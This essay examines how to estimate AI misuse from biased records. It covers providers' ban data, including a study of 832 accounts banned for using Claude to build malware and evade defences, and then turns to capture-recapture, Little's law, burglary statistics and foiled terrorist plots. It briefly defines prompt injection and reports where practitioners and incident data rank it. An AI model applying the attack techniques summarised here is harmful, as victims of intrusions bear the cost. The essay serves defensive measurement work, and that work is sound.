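Police, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins have the opposite problem, because they mostly see the actors who got through. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools cases from almost a hundred such contributors. Of its more than 31,000 security incidents, more than 22,000 (about 70%) were confirmed breaches, meaning that data is known to have reached someone who shouldn't have had it. An attack that a firewall blocks rarely reaches an investigator, so 70% is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed.

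The percentage of incidents that were confirmed breaches also varies by industry. In education, it was 96% (1,252 of 1,302), compared with 34% (1,300 of 3,809) in finance and insurance. A gap that large probably reflects differences in what gets reported, though schools may also have weaker defences than banks. Verizon warns that different reporting rules and levels of outside scrutiny affect comparisons between industries.

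Public records of attacks on AI systems seem to have the same gap. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares security practitioners' ranking of risks with 6,639 labelled incidents from public databases. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, ranked first among practitioners but twelfth in the incident data, with a margin of error from fourth to eighteenth. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies actively defend against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. Practitioners also gave high rankings to two newer threats that had almost no recorded incidents, which Lambros and Wilson attribute to a delay in reporting.

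An example with **invented numbers** illustrates the effect of both filters. Suppose 2,800 people misuse a provider's model for crime. Of these, 1,800 are unskilled and complete their crime 2% of the time, and 1,000 are skilled and complete it 20% of the time. The provider catches half of the unskilled people (900) and a tenth of the skilled ones (100), but bans them too late to change what they do.

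The caught actors complete 38 crimes (18 by unskilled actors and 20 by skilled ones), a completion rate of 3.8%. If the provider somehow learned that there were 2,800 actors in all and applied that rate to them, it would estimate 106 completed crimes. The true number is 236, with 36 by unskilled actors and 200 by skilled ones.

| Invented example | Actors | Skilled | Completed a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
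| Caught by the provider | 1,000 | 10% | 3.8% |
| Everyone | 2,800 | 36% | 8.4% |
| Known to investigators of completed crimes | 236 | 85% | 100% |

Even if investigators found every completed crime, which is the generous assumption in the last row, they would get a badly distorted picture of who misuses AI. They would think most misusers are skilled, while the provider would think hardly any are.

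Knowing the total number of actors doesn't fix the provider's estimate, because the actors it missed complete their crimes at a rate of 11%, nearly three times the rate of those it caught. The estimate gets even worse if bans work. If the provider had stopped all 1,000 caught actors in time, its record would contain no completed crimes, while the actors it missed would still have completed 198.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the provider catches half of the skilled actors and only a tenth of the unskilled ones, perhaps because its investigators spend their time on the most alarming leads. The completion rate among caught actors is then about 15%, and applying it to everyone gives an estimate of 427 completed crimes, when the true number is 236.

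Providers' data is probably biased in both directions. Automated filters should be better at catching crude requests, which would overrepresent unskilled actors, while investigators and the people who pick cases for publication favour serious cases. A completion rate taken from published threat reports could therefore be too low or too high, and it's impossible to tell which from the reports alone.

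### The 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied the largest set of misuse cases in this area for which a provider has explained how it chose them. Anthropic banned the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, having found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of how attackers operate. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different points in an attack, such as scouting a target or stealing data.

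This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. An observation seems to mean that one technique appeared in one account's summary, since there are nearly 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 distinct techniques. The total is not a count of attacks. The study uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably.

Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop attack tools, nearly always malware. About 65% used Claude to disguise files or code, 56% to collect data from a computer, and 55% to weaken security software. A person who asks for a program that steals files may get the "collect data" label even if the program never runs on a victim's machine, so these figures are not counts of thefts.

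Verizon used an earlier version of the same data and found that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques with at most one known malware example. Criminals may simply use AI mainly for familiar methods, but a company that looks for known attack patterns will mostly find those, and a catalogue of known techniques has no category for a truly new one. Guru and colleagues say the catalogue has no entries for some of the behaviour that worries them most, such as an AI agent linking the stages of an attack without human help.

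#### Did the actors get worse?

In the study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Almost all of the increase was movement from low to medium. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that less than 1% of the 793 actors in the 11-month version of the data were rated high or critical.

Guru and colleagues believe the actors themselves became more dangerous, with more low- and mid-skill people using Claude for live operations as well as preparation. The techniques shifted in that direction. Observations of account discovery, in which an intruder lists the user accounts on a system, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. But these changes are small compared with the jump in the risk ratings, and the most common techniques and the median number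 of techniques per account changed little.

Better detection could produce the same pattern, and the researchers concede that it may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at recognising intrusions in progress, it would ban more of the people carrying them out, and the ratings and mix of techniques would shift even if the actors hadn't changed.

A change in how accounts were selected could also produce this rise. If low-risk accounts became about 60% less likely to enter the sample, relative to the rest, the share rated medium or higher would rise from 33.5% to 56.1% even if the people misusing Claude stayed exactly the same. That would be a big change within a year, but a team that stopped writing up minor cases in detail could unintentionally produce a good part of it.

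Changes in how people use the product, such as a move from chatting to agents, are a weaker explanation for higher risk, at least in their simplest form. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic coding tool. But the study found no meaningful difference in risk between people who used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only agentic tools, so a change in the mix of products shouldn't matter much. Stronger models might, because the risk score includes how much the model contributed, and the same person with the same plan could therefore score higher later in the year.

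Some of the rise is probably real, since agents make hands-on intrusion easier for people with little skill, but the study can't show how much. A better test would run the same detectors over stored activity from both periods, then score a random sample of the flagged accounts, whether or not their records were detailed. Next year's figures will be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic has used the study's results to tune its detection towards the techniques that high-risk actors use. It should now catch more of these actors even if their number hasn't grown.

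#### Why so few late-stage observations?

Four tactics that tend to come late in an attack account for 8.7% of the observations: data theft (2.8%), damage or disruption (2.8%), gaining higher privileges on a system (2.4%) and lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others on the same network (0.7%). Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement. According to the study, this overall pattern was stable throughout the year. That seems to conflict with the first conclusion in Anthropic's announcement of the results, that threat actors are using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Both can be true only if the announcement is about a small group of dangerous actors rather than the typical one.

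Part of the imbalance arises because MITRE's catalogue lists 64 techniques for evading defences and far fewer for lateral movement, so an actor who does both will usually generate more observations of evasion. The late stages look less rare when counted by account instead of by observation, because 22.5% of the accounts used Claude to gain privileges or cause damage.

Guru and colleagues attribute the rest to the actors' behavior, saying that they use models more to prepare an attack than to adapt once they are inside a network. This is plausible because many attacks fail before they get that far, and intruders already have standard tools for the later stages. The popularity of Claude Code gives this explanation some support, because Anthropic should often have been able to see the commands if the actors had been using it to move through networks.

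But Anthropic has a worse view of the late stages. A criminal can have Claude write a program and then run it somewhere else. Someone who is about to rob a company also has more reason to switch to a private model or a stolen key than someone who is still writing code. And if Anthropic bans an account while its owner is building malware, that account's record will include no late stage, even if the owner finishes the attack the next day with another model. The sooner a provider detects and bans people, the more its records will consist of preparation.

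Comparing accounts by how long they were active before the ban could separate these explanations. If late-stage work is much more common among the long-lived accounts, early bans are keeping much of it out of the records. Until someone makes this comparison, the 2.8% of observations that involve data theft can't be used to estimate how many of the 832 account holders went on to steal data.

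## How can the number of undetected operations be estimated?

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for offences that happen but appear in no official record. The dark figure of AI misuse includes every operation that the filters in the previous section removed, so nobody can count it directly. Researchers in other fields have estimated similar hidden numbers in two ways. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them. Little's law, from the mathematics of queues, multiplies the rate at which operations start by their average duration to give the average number under way.

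### Capture–recapture

Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. For example, they net some fish, mark them, put them back, and later net a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Researchers estimating the size of hidden human populations use the records of different organisations in place of the two catches. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea back to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661. Statisticians have since used it to estimate war deaths. The UK Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) cites a study that estimated 61,007 to 77,552 killings in Peru's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000.

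With two lists, the formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of cases on both, and N is the total, including the cases on neither.

In an invented example, a provider lists 200 operations that misused its model in a year. Firms that investigate break-ins and frauds list 150 operations that used AI, and 30 operations are on both lists. The provider therefore caught 30 of the investigators' 150, or 20%. If it caught the same share of all operations, its 200 are 20% of the total, N, which is 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 320 different operations, so about 680 are on neither.

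The estimate is sensitive to the number of shared cases, which could easily have been 25 or 35 by chance instead of 30. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 700 to 1,260 operations. This interval accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the population is closed, analysts match the lists correctly, the lists are independent, and every operation is equally likely to be caught. All of these assumptions are doubtful for AI misuse.

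### What goes wrong with AI misuse

A closed population is one that nothing enters or leaves while the lists are being compiled. Scams and hacking campaigns start and stop during that time. Detection dates also differ: a provider may ban an intruder in March, but the victim's investigators may not find the break-in until September. If one list covers the spring and the other the autumn, short operations can appear on only one of them, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Analysts can reduce this error by dating each operation to when it was active instead of when someone found it.

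Matching is probably harder. The provider identifies an operation by its accounts and prompts, while investigators identify it by its malware, web domains and victims. If analysts miss 10 of the 30 true matches in the invented example, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500, while false matches lower it.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much the method of matching records matters in a related problem, estimating how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. The true number was known because a separate program recorded every action. When Theodoro matched records by exact identifiers, about 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true number. When Theodoro matched them by what each action did, that share fell to 89% in one test environment and 40% in the other.

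Investigators also often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Suppose 75 of the 150 operations on their list didn't use it. Then n₂ should be 75, and the estimate of AI-assisted operations falls to 500.

Independence means that being on one list doesn't change an operation's chance of being on the other. Successful bans violate this assumption by keeping operations off the investigators' list. Suppose there are 1,000 operations, and the provider detects 200 but bans half of those before they reach any victim. Investigators can then find only the other 900. If they find a sixth of those, or 150, about 17 will also be on the provider's list. The formula then gives an estimate of nearly 1,800 operations, because the bans have reduced the overlap between the lists.

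The provider can correct for this if it knows which bans came before an operation reached victims. It can leave those 100 operations out, estimate the number that reached victims (100 × 150 / 17, or about 900), and add the 100 back. But as earlier sections showed, providers often don't know whether an operation had reached anyone.

Tips between companies have the opposite effect, because each one adds to the overlap between their lists and lowers the estimate. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the fake accounts in Kenya, for example, so that network's presence on both lists is little evidence of how many networks either company would have found alone.

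Some operations are also much easier to catch than others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 are conspicuous and 800 are quiet. The provider catches 60% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the quiet ones, which makes 200. Investigators catch 45% and 7.5%, which makes 150. The lists are the same length as before, but they now share 60 operations, 54 of them conspicuous, and the formula gives 500. The estimate is half the true number because the provider and the investigators are both more likely to catch the same careless actors. The formula would still work if this were true of only one of them, so a second list that finds cases in a different way is more useful than a longer one.

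Theodoro's live test supports this. Two of the logs were prone to fail in the same outage. The estimated range from those two alone contained the true number in 10 of 277 usable runs, compared with 269 when Theodoro added a record of the state the agents left the system in. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting them all as failures would make the second result 269 of 300. For AI misuse, two providers' ban lists are probably like the two logs, and evidence from victims is more like the record of the end state.

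A bad estimate can also look almost as precise as a good one. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost a fifth more of exactly those actions that the end-state record couldn't show. The intervals barely widened, but only 19% of them contained the true number.

### Three or more lists, and the modern slavery dispute

Three lists, A, B and C, divide the known cases into seven groups, such as those on A only, those on A and B but not C, and those on all three. The size of the eighth group, the cases on no list, is unknown. The third list lets analysts measure how strongly each pair of lists is linked and correct for it. This extension is called multiple systems estimation.

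The correction needs an assumption of its own. Analysts usually assume that the link between A and B is as strong among cases on C as among cases not on C (in the jargon, that there is no three-way interaction). The number on no list is then

n₀ = (n_A × n_B × n_C × n_ABC) / (n_AB × n_AC × n_BC)

where n_A counts the cases on A only, n_AB those on A and B only, and n_ABC those on all three. The last of these is usually tiny. If it goes from one case to two, the estimate of the hidden cases doubles. More lists allow more complicated models, but every model has to assume something about the cases nobody saw, and Binette and Steorts explain that the observed data can't test that assumption.

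The best-known dispute over such estimates concerns the number of modern slavery victims in the UK. *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) used 2013 records from police, charities, local authorities and others. The records contained 2,744 potential victims, about 91% of whom appeared on only one list. The paper estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 victims in total, and this estimate informed the debates that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

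Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, refitted the same data with different assumptions:

| Links between lists that the model allows | Estimated victims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that passed a significance test (the published approach) | 11,313 | 9,889 to 13,063 |
| All pairs | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Pairs and triples, chosen by another common procedure | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |
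| All pairs and triples | 3,392 | 2,751 to 64,373 |

They also simulated 10,000 data sets with a known answer and no three-way interactions. The published approach produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 39% of the time. Allowing for all pairs raised this to 94% but made the intervals much wider. When they simulated data that did have three-way interactions, the published approach's intervals never contained the true value. They concluded that researchers should stop using the method for this purpose and track the number of known victims instead.

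*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defends the method. The critics answered in *Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), which relays some of the defence, including the arguments that the method is widely accepted and that the simulation should have treated the pairs that failed the significance test as truly unlinked. The critics replied that a sound method has to work whatever the truth is, but they acknowledged progress on the narrow intervals. A newer technique that refits the model to resampled data widens the UK interval to between 9,300 and 14,300, and in one test such intervals contained the truth 90% of the time. The technique doesn't help with three-way interactions.

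Silverman has also been fairly cautious about the estimate. In *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2019) reports that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers. In *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK*, Silverman (2020) called the estimate tentative and doubted that repeating it would allow a meaningful comparison, partly because the Act had probably changed how victims come into the records. That same month, the UK's Office for National Statistics advised against repeating the method. The Anti-Slavery Commissioner's 2025 review nevertheless recommends using it again, every three years, as the least biased option for modern slavery as a whole. Researchers at the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab, which was Silverman's affiliation on the 2019 paper, wrote that review.

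The critics seem right that the published interval was too narrow, but that alone doesn't make the method worthless. No one has published an estimate of undetected AI misuse operations, so a range like 6,000 to 21,000 would be real progress, as long as the publisher gave the whole range and said which links between lists the model excluded. Judging by the last row of the table, the range may need to be even wider.

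### Operations in progress

Little's law needs only one list, but that list has to include dates. It states that

number in progress = rate of starting × average duration

If two customers an hour enter a café and each stays for half an hour, there is on average one customer inside.

Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, used the law to estimate how many terrorist plots were under way at any one time between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011. Kaplan found 35 plots with specific plans to attack Americans, mostly through a database of federal prosecutions. Seven ended in an attempted or completed attack and 28 in arrests.

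Nobody knows exactly when a plot begins, so Kaplan looked for the earliest and latest plausible start dates, and found both for 30 of the 35 plots. For the plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, the earliest was 3 January 2006, when the suspects practised shooting, and the latest was 11 August, when one of them scouted the base. Kaplan treated every date in between as equally likely to be the start of the plot, which ended in May 2007.

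Kaplan also had to correct the durations for truncation, because the data include only plots that ended within the study period. Plots that started late are disproportionately short, since one that began in early 2011 is included only if it was over by the end of June. Plots that started early are disproportionately long, since one that began in 2000 had to last past 11 September 2001. Kaplan corrected for both by dividing the likelihood of each observed duration by the probability that a plot with that start would end within the period. The estimated mean duration was 270 days, with 95% of plots lasting between 33 and 750 days.

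Thirty plots in 9.8 years is 3.06 a year. Multiplying that rate by a duration of 270 days, or 0.74 years, gives about 2.3 plots in progress at a time (95% interval 1.4 to 3.6). Scaling up by 35/30 to include the five plots without usable dates gives 2.6, assuming those five lasted about as long as the others.

As a check, Kaplan added up the plots known to be active on each date. The total fluctuated around 2.3 for eight years and then fell to zero by the end of June 2011. The fall is an artefact, because the data couldn't yet include plots still under way on that day. For the same reason, a provider's count of active operations will be misleadingly low for the most recent months.

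**The method counts only plots that end in an attack or an arrest.** Kaplan excludes plots that end without either, so the 2.6 figure covers only plots under way that would later come to light, and the number of people planning attacks could have been much higher. This restriction is a bigger problem for AI misuse, because a fraud or a theft of secrets can succeed without anyone ever connecting it to an operation, while a successful terrorist attack is public.

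OpenAI's reports provide one of the two numbers needed, a rate of about two disrupted networks a month. The other is how long the average network misused ChatGPT before its ban. If that was six months, an invented figure, then about 12 networks that OpenAI would eventually ban and report were active at any time. If it was 18 months, the number would be 36. OpenAI could probably replace the invented figure with a real one, because its own records should show when each account's misuse began. It would have to correct for truncation. It would also have to correct for any growth in misuse, because growth makes short operations overrepresented among those that have already ended.

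### What providers would have to share

The published threat reports won't do for either method, because companies choose the cases for their interest. The methods need every operation a provider detected in a period, with a few facts about each:

| Fact about each operation | What it is for |
|---|---|
| An agreed rule for what counts as one operation | Stops one actor's 20 accounts from counting as 20 operations |
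| First and last known activity | Puts the lists on the same period, and gives durations for Little's law |
| Web domains, malware fingerprints, payment addresses | Lets analysts match cases across lists |
| Who found it, and whether a tip came first | Separates independent finds from referrals |
| Whether the ban came before contact with victims | Allows the repair for early bans |
| How it ended | Separates bans from operations that stopped by themselves |

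A trusted third party could match providers' lists using scrambled identifiers and release only the sizes of the overlaps, so providers wouldn't have to publish their lists. The Anti-Slavery Commissioner's review recommends something similar for the UK Home Office. The department currently merges repeat referrals of the same person into one record, which destroys the overlap the method depends on.

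Public databases of AI incidents make a poor second list. They rely on public disclosure, so a provider that publishes a case may put it on both lists. Mengesha and colleagues note that two of the best-known databases define an incident differently. They also note that one of the two, run by the OECD, groups news in four-day windows, which can split a single incident into several entries. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of incidents involving AI agents, warns that none of its counts estimates how common such incidents are.

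Sharing lists of detected cases helps defenders stop misuse, but it makes estimates less reliable because the lists are no longer independent. Light Blue Touchpaper (2008), a security research blog, reported that phishing websites survived about five days longer when the company hired to take them down was completely unaware of them, often because a competitor hadn't shared its list. This lack of sharing put an estimated extra $326 million a year at risk. Companies shouldn't withhold tips to improve an estimate, and recording which cases they had found before any tip arrived would preserve most of the information.

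No published work appears to use either method to estimate the number of AI misuse operations. The closest use in AI is Theodoro's count of unlogged agent actions. In cybercrime, *Fishing for phishes* (Weaver and Collins, 2007) applied capture–recapture to two lists of phishing sites.

*Discovering Phishing Dropboxes Using Email Metadata* (Moore and Clayton, 2012) is a more useful model for an AI provider because it starts from what a single company could observe. Moore and Clayton typed fake login details into 170 phishing pages that imitated PayPal, and 28 of the pages (about 16%) sent the details to mailboxes at one email provider. Between 20 and 29 criminals seemed to be using that provider in July 2012. Moore and Clayton used the 16% share to scale this up to 122 to 164 criminals in total, which they regard as an upper bound. They had counted some 26,900 PayPal phishing web addresses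 that month, or roughly 200 per criminal. The method assumes that criminals who use this provider resemble those who don't, an assumption Moore and Clayton call "rather sweeping".

An AI company could do the same with help from the police. The police would draw a random sample of confirmed online frauds, for example 200, and give the company the web domains and payment addresses involved. The company would then search its records for them. If it found 20 of the frauds and had already detected 5 of those, its detection rate for frauds that reach the police would be about 25%. This estimate would be too high if the search missed the same careful actors as the company's filters, but it would be based on measurement, and the company would need to disclose only two numbers.

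## How often do attempted crimes succeed, and what do foiled ones show?

Estimating harm requires a completion rate, the share of attempts that succeed, as well as N, the number of attempts. No provider has published a completion rate for AI misuse. Criminologists have measured completion rates for older crimes, chiefly burglary, car theft and terrorism. Those percentages don't carry over to AI, but the research shows what raises or lowers a completion rate and how easily crime records distort it.

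### Where preparation ends

A completion rate depends on how far along a crime must be before an analyst counts it as an attempt. Criminal courts also have to decide where an attempt begins, because the law punishes attempts but mostly not preparation.

Under US federal law, a person attempts a crime by intending to commit it and taking a "substantial step" towards it, which must go beyond mere preparation, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal overview *Attempt* (2025). The Model Penal Code, which most US states use as a guide for their own statutes, lists conduct that can qualify, including lying in wait for a victim, luring one to the scene, scouting the place, and possessing materials specially designed for the crime. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Attempt*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires the defendant's actions to show beyond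 question that the crime would have gone ahead if nothing outside the defendant's control had stopped it.

In England and Wales, the statute on *Attempting to commit an offence* requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In a note on one ruling, *Christopher John Moore v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2010), the lawyers' association LCCSA reports that the judges said the act must be close enough to the final one that common sense would treat it as part of carrying out the plan.

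Much of what providers call attempted misuse would probably count as preparation under these tests. The Date Bait scammers were preparing when they asked ChatGPT for advertising copy, and they were attempting fraud when a "mentor" pressed a man on Telegram to pay. A court could treat running the ads, which came between those steps, as either preparation or an attempt. The Congressional Research Service gives an example similar to the cases in threat reports: a court might find that someone who studied a bank's auditing procedures had only prepared to defraud it.

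Of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, which may or may not count as attempting a crime. An American court might treat finished malware as material specially designed for a crime, but a half-working program on someone's laptop is much weaker evidence that a crime was about to happen.

The completion rate can vary several-fold depending on which step counts as the start of an attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a model for a fake bank login page. Of those, 300 put the page online, 200 of those send someone the link, and 50 of those obtain a password. The completion rate is 5% of those who asked, 17% of those who put the page online, and 25% of those who sent the link.

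The point at which an act counts as an attempt also varies with the type of crime. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal courts still follow Oliver Wendell Holmes's view that the graver the crime, the further from completion an act can be and still count as a substantial step. AI providers seem to apply a similar rule. Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application about the chikungunya virus, which is many steps away from anyone falling ill, while a scammer can often get a message translated without setting off a filter. Counts of attempts in biology therefore start much further from harm than counts in fraud, so a lower completion rate in biology wouldn't by itself mean that biological misuse is harder.

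An attempt also requires intent, which a provider has to infer from text. In a criminal case over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, prosecutors used the defendant's ChatGPT conversations as evidence. The defendant pleaded not guilty, and the defence lawyer argued that such logs are "neither a confession nor a crime scene", as quoted by KRDO.

Finally, a person can be guilty of an attempt that could never have worked. If someone presses the button on a bomb that the police have secretly made harmless, the fact that it couldn't explode is generally no defence. This rule makes sense for deciding whom to punish, but a count of attempted crimes will therefore include some that had no chance of causing harm.

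### What household surveys show about burglary

Victim surveys are the best source on failed crimes because interviewers ask a random sample of households about crimes against them, including those they didn't report to the police. In the 1984 British Crime Survey, which covered England and Wales, about two-fifths of burglaries were attempts in which the burglar failed to get in.

*Burglary of Domestic Dwellings* (Budd, 1999) estimates that in 1997 burglars failed to get into a home 761,000 times and got in 878,000 times, and that 664,000 of the successful burglaries ended in theft. Criminologists usually use "attempt" only for a try that failed, but attempts in the sense used so far include both groups, a total of 1,639,000. The completion rate was 54% if a burglary is complete when the burglar gets in, and 41% if something must also be stolen. Analysts of hacking must likewise choose whether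 to count break-ins or thefts.

Failed burglaries did roughly £77 million of damage in 1997, a little under a fifth of the total from all burglaries. Damage averaged £101 in a failed burglary and £389 in one with entry. A fifth of the victims of failed burglaries said the attempt had affected them very much. The formula N × c × L omits these harms because it counts losses only from completed attempts. For AI misuse, the equivalent would be the cost of investigating and cleaning up after a failed intrusion.

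Even a survey misses some failed burglaries, because it counts an attempt only if there is clear evidence that someone physically tried to get in, such as a scratched lock. A burglar who tries a door handle, finds it locked and walks on leaves no such evidence. The true completion rate was therefore probably below 54%, by an unknown amount.

Police records miss many more failed crimes than completed ones. In *Burglary*, a review of the research, Bernasco (2011) reports that victims tell the police about roughly 80% of completed burglaries and 40% of failed ones. If those rates are applied to the 1997 figures, the police would have heard about 702,000 completed burglaries and 304,000 failed ones. An analyst working from police reports would put the completion rate at 70% instead of 54%. With Budd's reporting rates for that survey, 78% and 45%, the analyst would get 67%.

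That error is fairly mild because burglary often succeeds and many victims of failed burglaries call the police. The error can be much larger for a crime that rarely succeeds and whose failures go unnoticed. Suppose a scam reaches 10,000 people and succeeds with 100 of them, a completion rate of 1%. If half of the 100 victims go to the police, along with 1% of the 9,900 people who didn't fall for it, the police will record 50 completed frauds and 99 failed ones, a completion rate of 34%.

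Police records also overstate the average loss, L. In American survey data for 2005 that Bernasco reproduces, victims reported to the police 86% of burglaries with losses of $1,000 or more, but only 27% of those with losses between $50 and $99. Taking both c and L from police files therefore inflates the harm estimate twice, unless the number of attempts comes from the same files and is low enough to compensate.

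### What happened when security improved

Burglary and car theft in England and Wales peaked around 1993 and then began a long decline. Farrell (2016), in *Attempted Crime and the Crime Drop*, compared completed and failed crimes in the same national survey and found that failed ones started to fall two to four years after completed ones.

Between 1993 and 1997, completed burglaries per household fell by 21%, while failed attempts fell by only 2.1%. These figures include burglaries of detached sheds and garages, where completed crimes fell by 22% and failed attempts rose by 4%. Between 1993 and 1995, completed thefts of and from vehicles fell by 4%, while failed attempts rose by 3%.

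Farrell also found that the number of failed attempts per 100 completed vehicle-related thefts rose from 10 in 1981 to 30 in 1995, then fell to 16 by 2013. Thieves therefore succeeded in about 91% of the attempts that owners noticed in 1981, 77% in 1995 and 86% in 2013.

Farrell attributes this to better security. At first, stronger locks and electronic immobilisers made more thefts fail, so completed crimes fell while offenders kept trying about as often. After repeated failures, many gave up. Teenagers were probably the easiest to put off, and since young offenders often start with burglary and car crime, fewer people became experienced thieves. Those who remained were somewhat more skilled, or better at choosing easy targets, and failed less often. The completion rate therefore recovered after 1995 even though there was far less crime.

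This account is plausible, but the evidence for the delay is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Budd's 95% confidence interval for failed burglaries in 1997 runs from 667,000 to 855,000, or about 12% either side of the estimate. If the 1993 figure was about as uncertain, failed attempts could have fallen by about 15% over the four years, which is not far from the fall in completed burglaries. Vehicle crime also shows a delay, which supports Farrell's case, though both results come from the same survey.

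According to Budd, failed burglaries nearly doubled between 1981 and 1987 while completed ones rose by 38%, but between 1987 and 1991 failed burglaries fell while completed ones kept rising. Security alone could explain the second change only if homes became easier to break into in the late 1980s.

Farrell considers whether burglary and car crime simply took a while to "fall out of fashion" among teenagers, but suspects this is mostly a face-saving way for young people to describe crimes that had become too difficult. Farrell also finds it hard to see how changes in policing, imprisonment, drug markets or the age of the population could explain the delay. But imprisonment seems to deserve more consideration. If the courts had locked up the most capable burglars, the rest would have kept trying and failed more often, and completed crimes would have fallen before attempts did. Better locks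 may also have made failures easier to notice, since forcing a deadlock leaves more damage than trying a handle.

#### Reading a rise in blocked misuse

If Farrell is right, a rising number of blocked attempts to misuse AI could be a sign that harm is falling. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that every attempt ends up either blocked or completed:

| Invented example | Attempts | Blocked | Completed | Completion rate |
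|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new safeguards | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| One year after | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Four years after | 500 | 350 | 150 | 30% |

The number of attempts stayed the same and then halved, while completed crimes fell throughout. The number of blocked attempts alone would be misleading, because it rose by 60% and then fell by more than half. The completion rate isn't a reliable guide to harm either, since it rises in the last row while completed crimes fall.

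But 800 blocked attempts could also come from a year with no new safeguards in which people made 1,600 attempts and completed half of them. That year would have four times as many completed crimes as the second row. Farrell could distinguish these situations because the survey recorded completed burglaries as well as failed ones. Providers publish little about the attempts that got past them, so an outsider can't tell from a rise in bans or refusals whether safeguards are improving or misuse is growing.

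### Terrorist plots that never became attacks

Terrorism researchers have a closer equivalent to a provider's list of disrupted operations, because the authorities stop many plots before anyone gets hurt. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, summarises 121 plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017. The wider project also covers 314 plots in allied countries. It uses four labels, and one plot can have several:

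- **Completed:** the plotters carried out their intended actions to the final stage, whether or not these had the physical effect they wanted.
- **Successful:** the physical act they planned took place, whatever the number of deaths.
- **Failed:** the plot went wrong because of the plotters themselves, who made a technical mistake or changed their minds.
- **Foiled:** somebody intervened, such as the police, a relative or a bystander.

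A bomber who plants a device that doesn't go off has completed the plot without succeeding. Crimes such as fraud aren't complete until the victim pays, so their completion rate is closer to a measure of what START calls "successful".

The outcomes of the American plots, with the number that were only foiled worked out from START's other figures, were:

| Outcome | Plots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 15 | 12% |
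| Partly successful | 10 | 8% |
| Foiled | 83 | 69% |
| Both failed and foiled | 7 | 6% |
| Failed | 6 | 5% |

Many of these plots were at an early stage when the authorities learned of them. For 114 plots, START could establish when the authorities or others found out and how far the plot got. In 61 of them, the plotters were still only communicating their intent at the time of discovery. Of those 61, 13 went no further and 21 ended while the plotters were trying to acquire weapons or other means. Another 12 continued to the moment of the supposed attack, mostly because undercover officers had supplied inert weapons and waited for the plotters to use or collect them.

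In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley use "plot attrition" for the tendency of plots to fail before they become attacks, whether through police intervention or for other reasons. They found that common methods of predicting terrorism can give different results depending on whether researchers count plots or attacks. Adjusting for the strength of a country's security services didn't solve the problem.

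A large share of terrorist plots never become attacks, and that share varies a lot between countries. Nesser (2024), in *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)*, calculates that counting only attacks would miss 58.2% of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe. In a lecture published as the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots*, Nesser compared Britain, where the authorities foiled 74% of plots, with France, where they foiled 41%. Britain also had a very high number of plots, but counting only attacks makes France look like an exceptional target. Similarly, jihadist attacks in Europe fell by about half in 2018, but the total of attacks and foiled plots was still higher than in any year before 2015.

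Comparing AI companies by confirmed harm would have the same problem, because a company with few confirmed victims might have few criminals among its users, or many criminals and good investigators.

### Would the foiled plots have succeeded?

Nobody foiled any part of 22 of the 121 plots in START's data. Of these 22, 15 succeeded, one partly succeeded and partly failed, and six failed without outside intervention, so 16 (73%) achieved at least some of what the plotters intended. As a rough first estimate, if the 83 plots in the "foiled" row would have succeeded at the same rate, the authorities prevented about 60 attacks.

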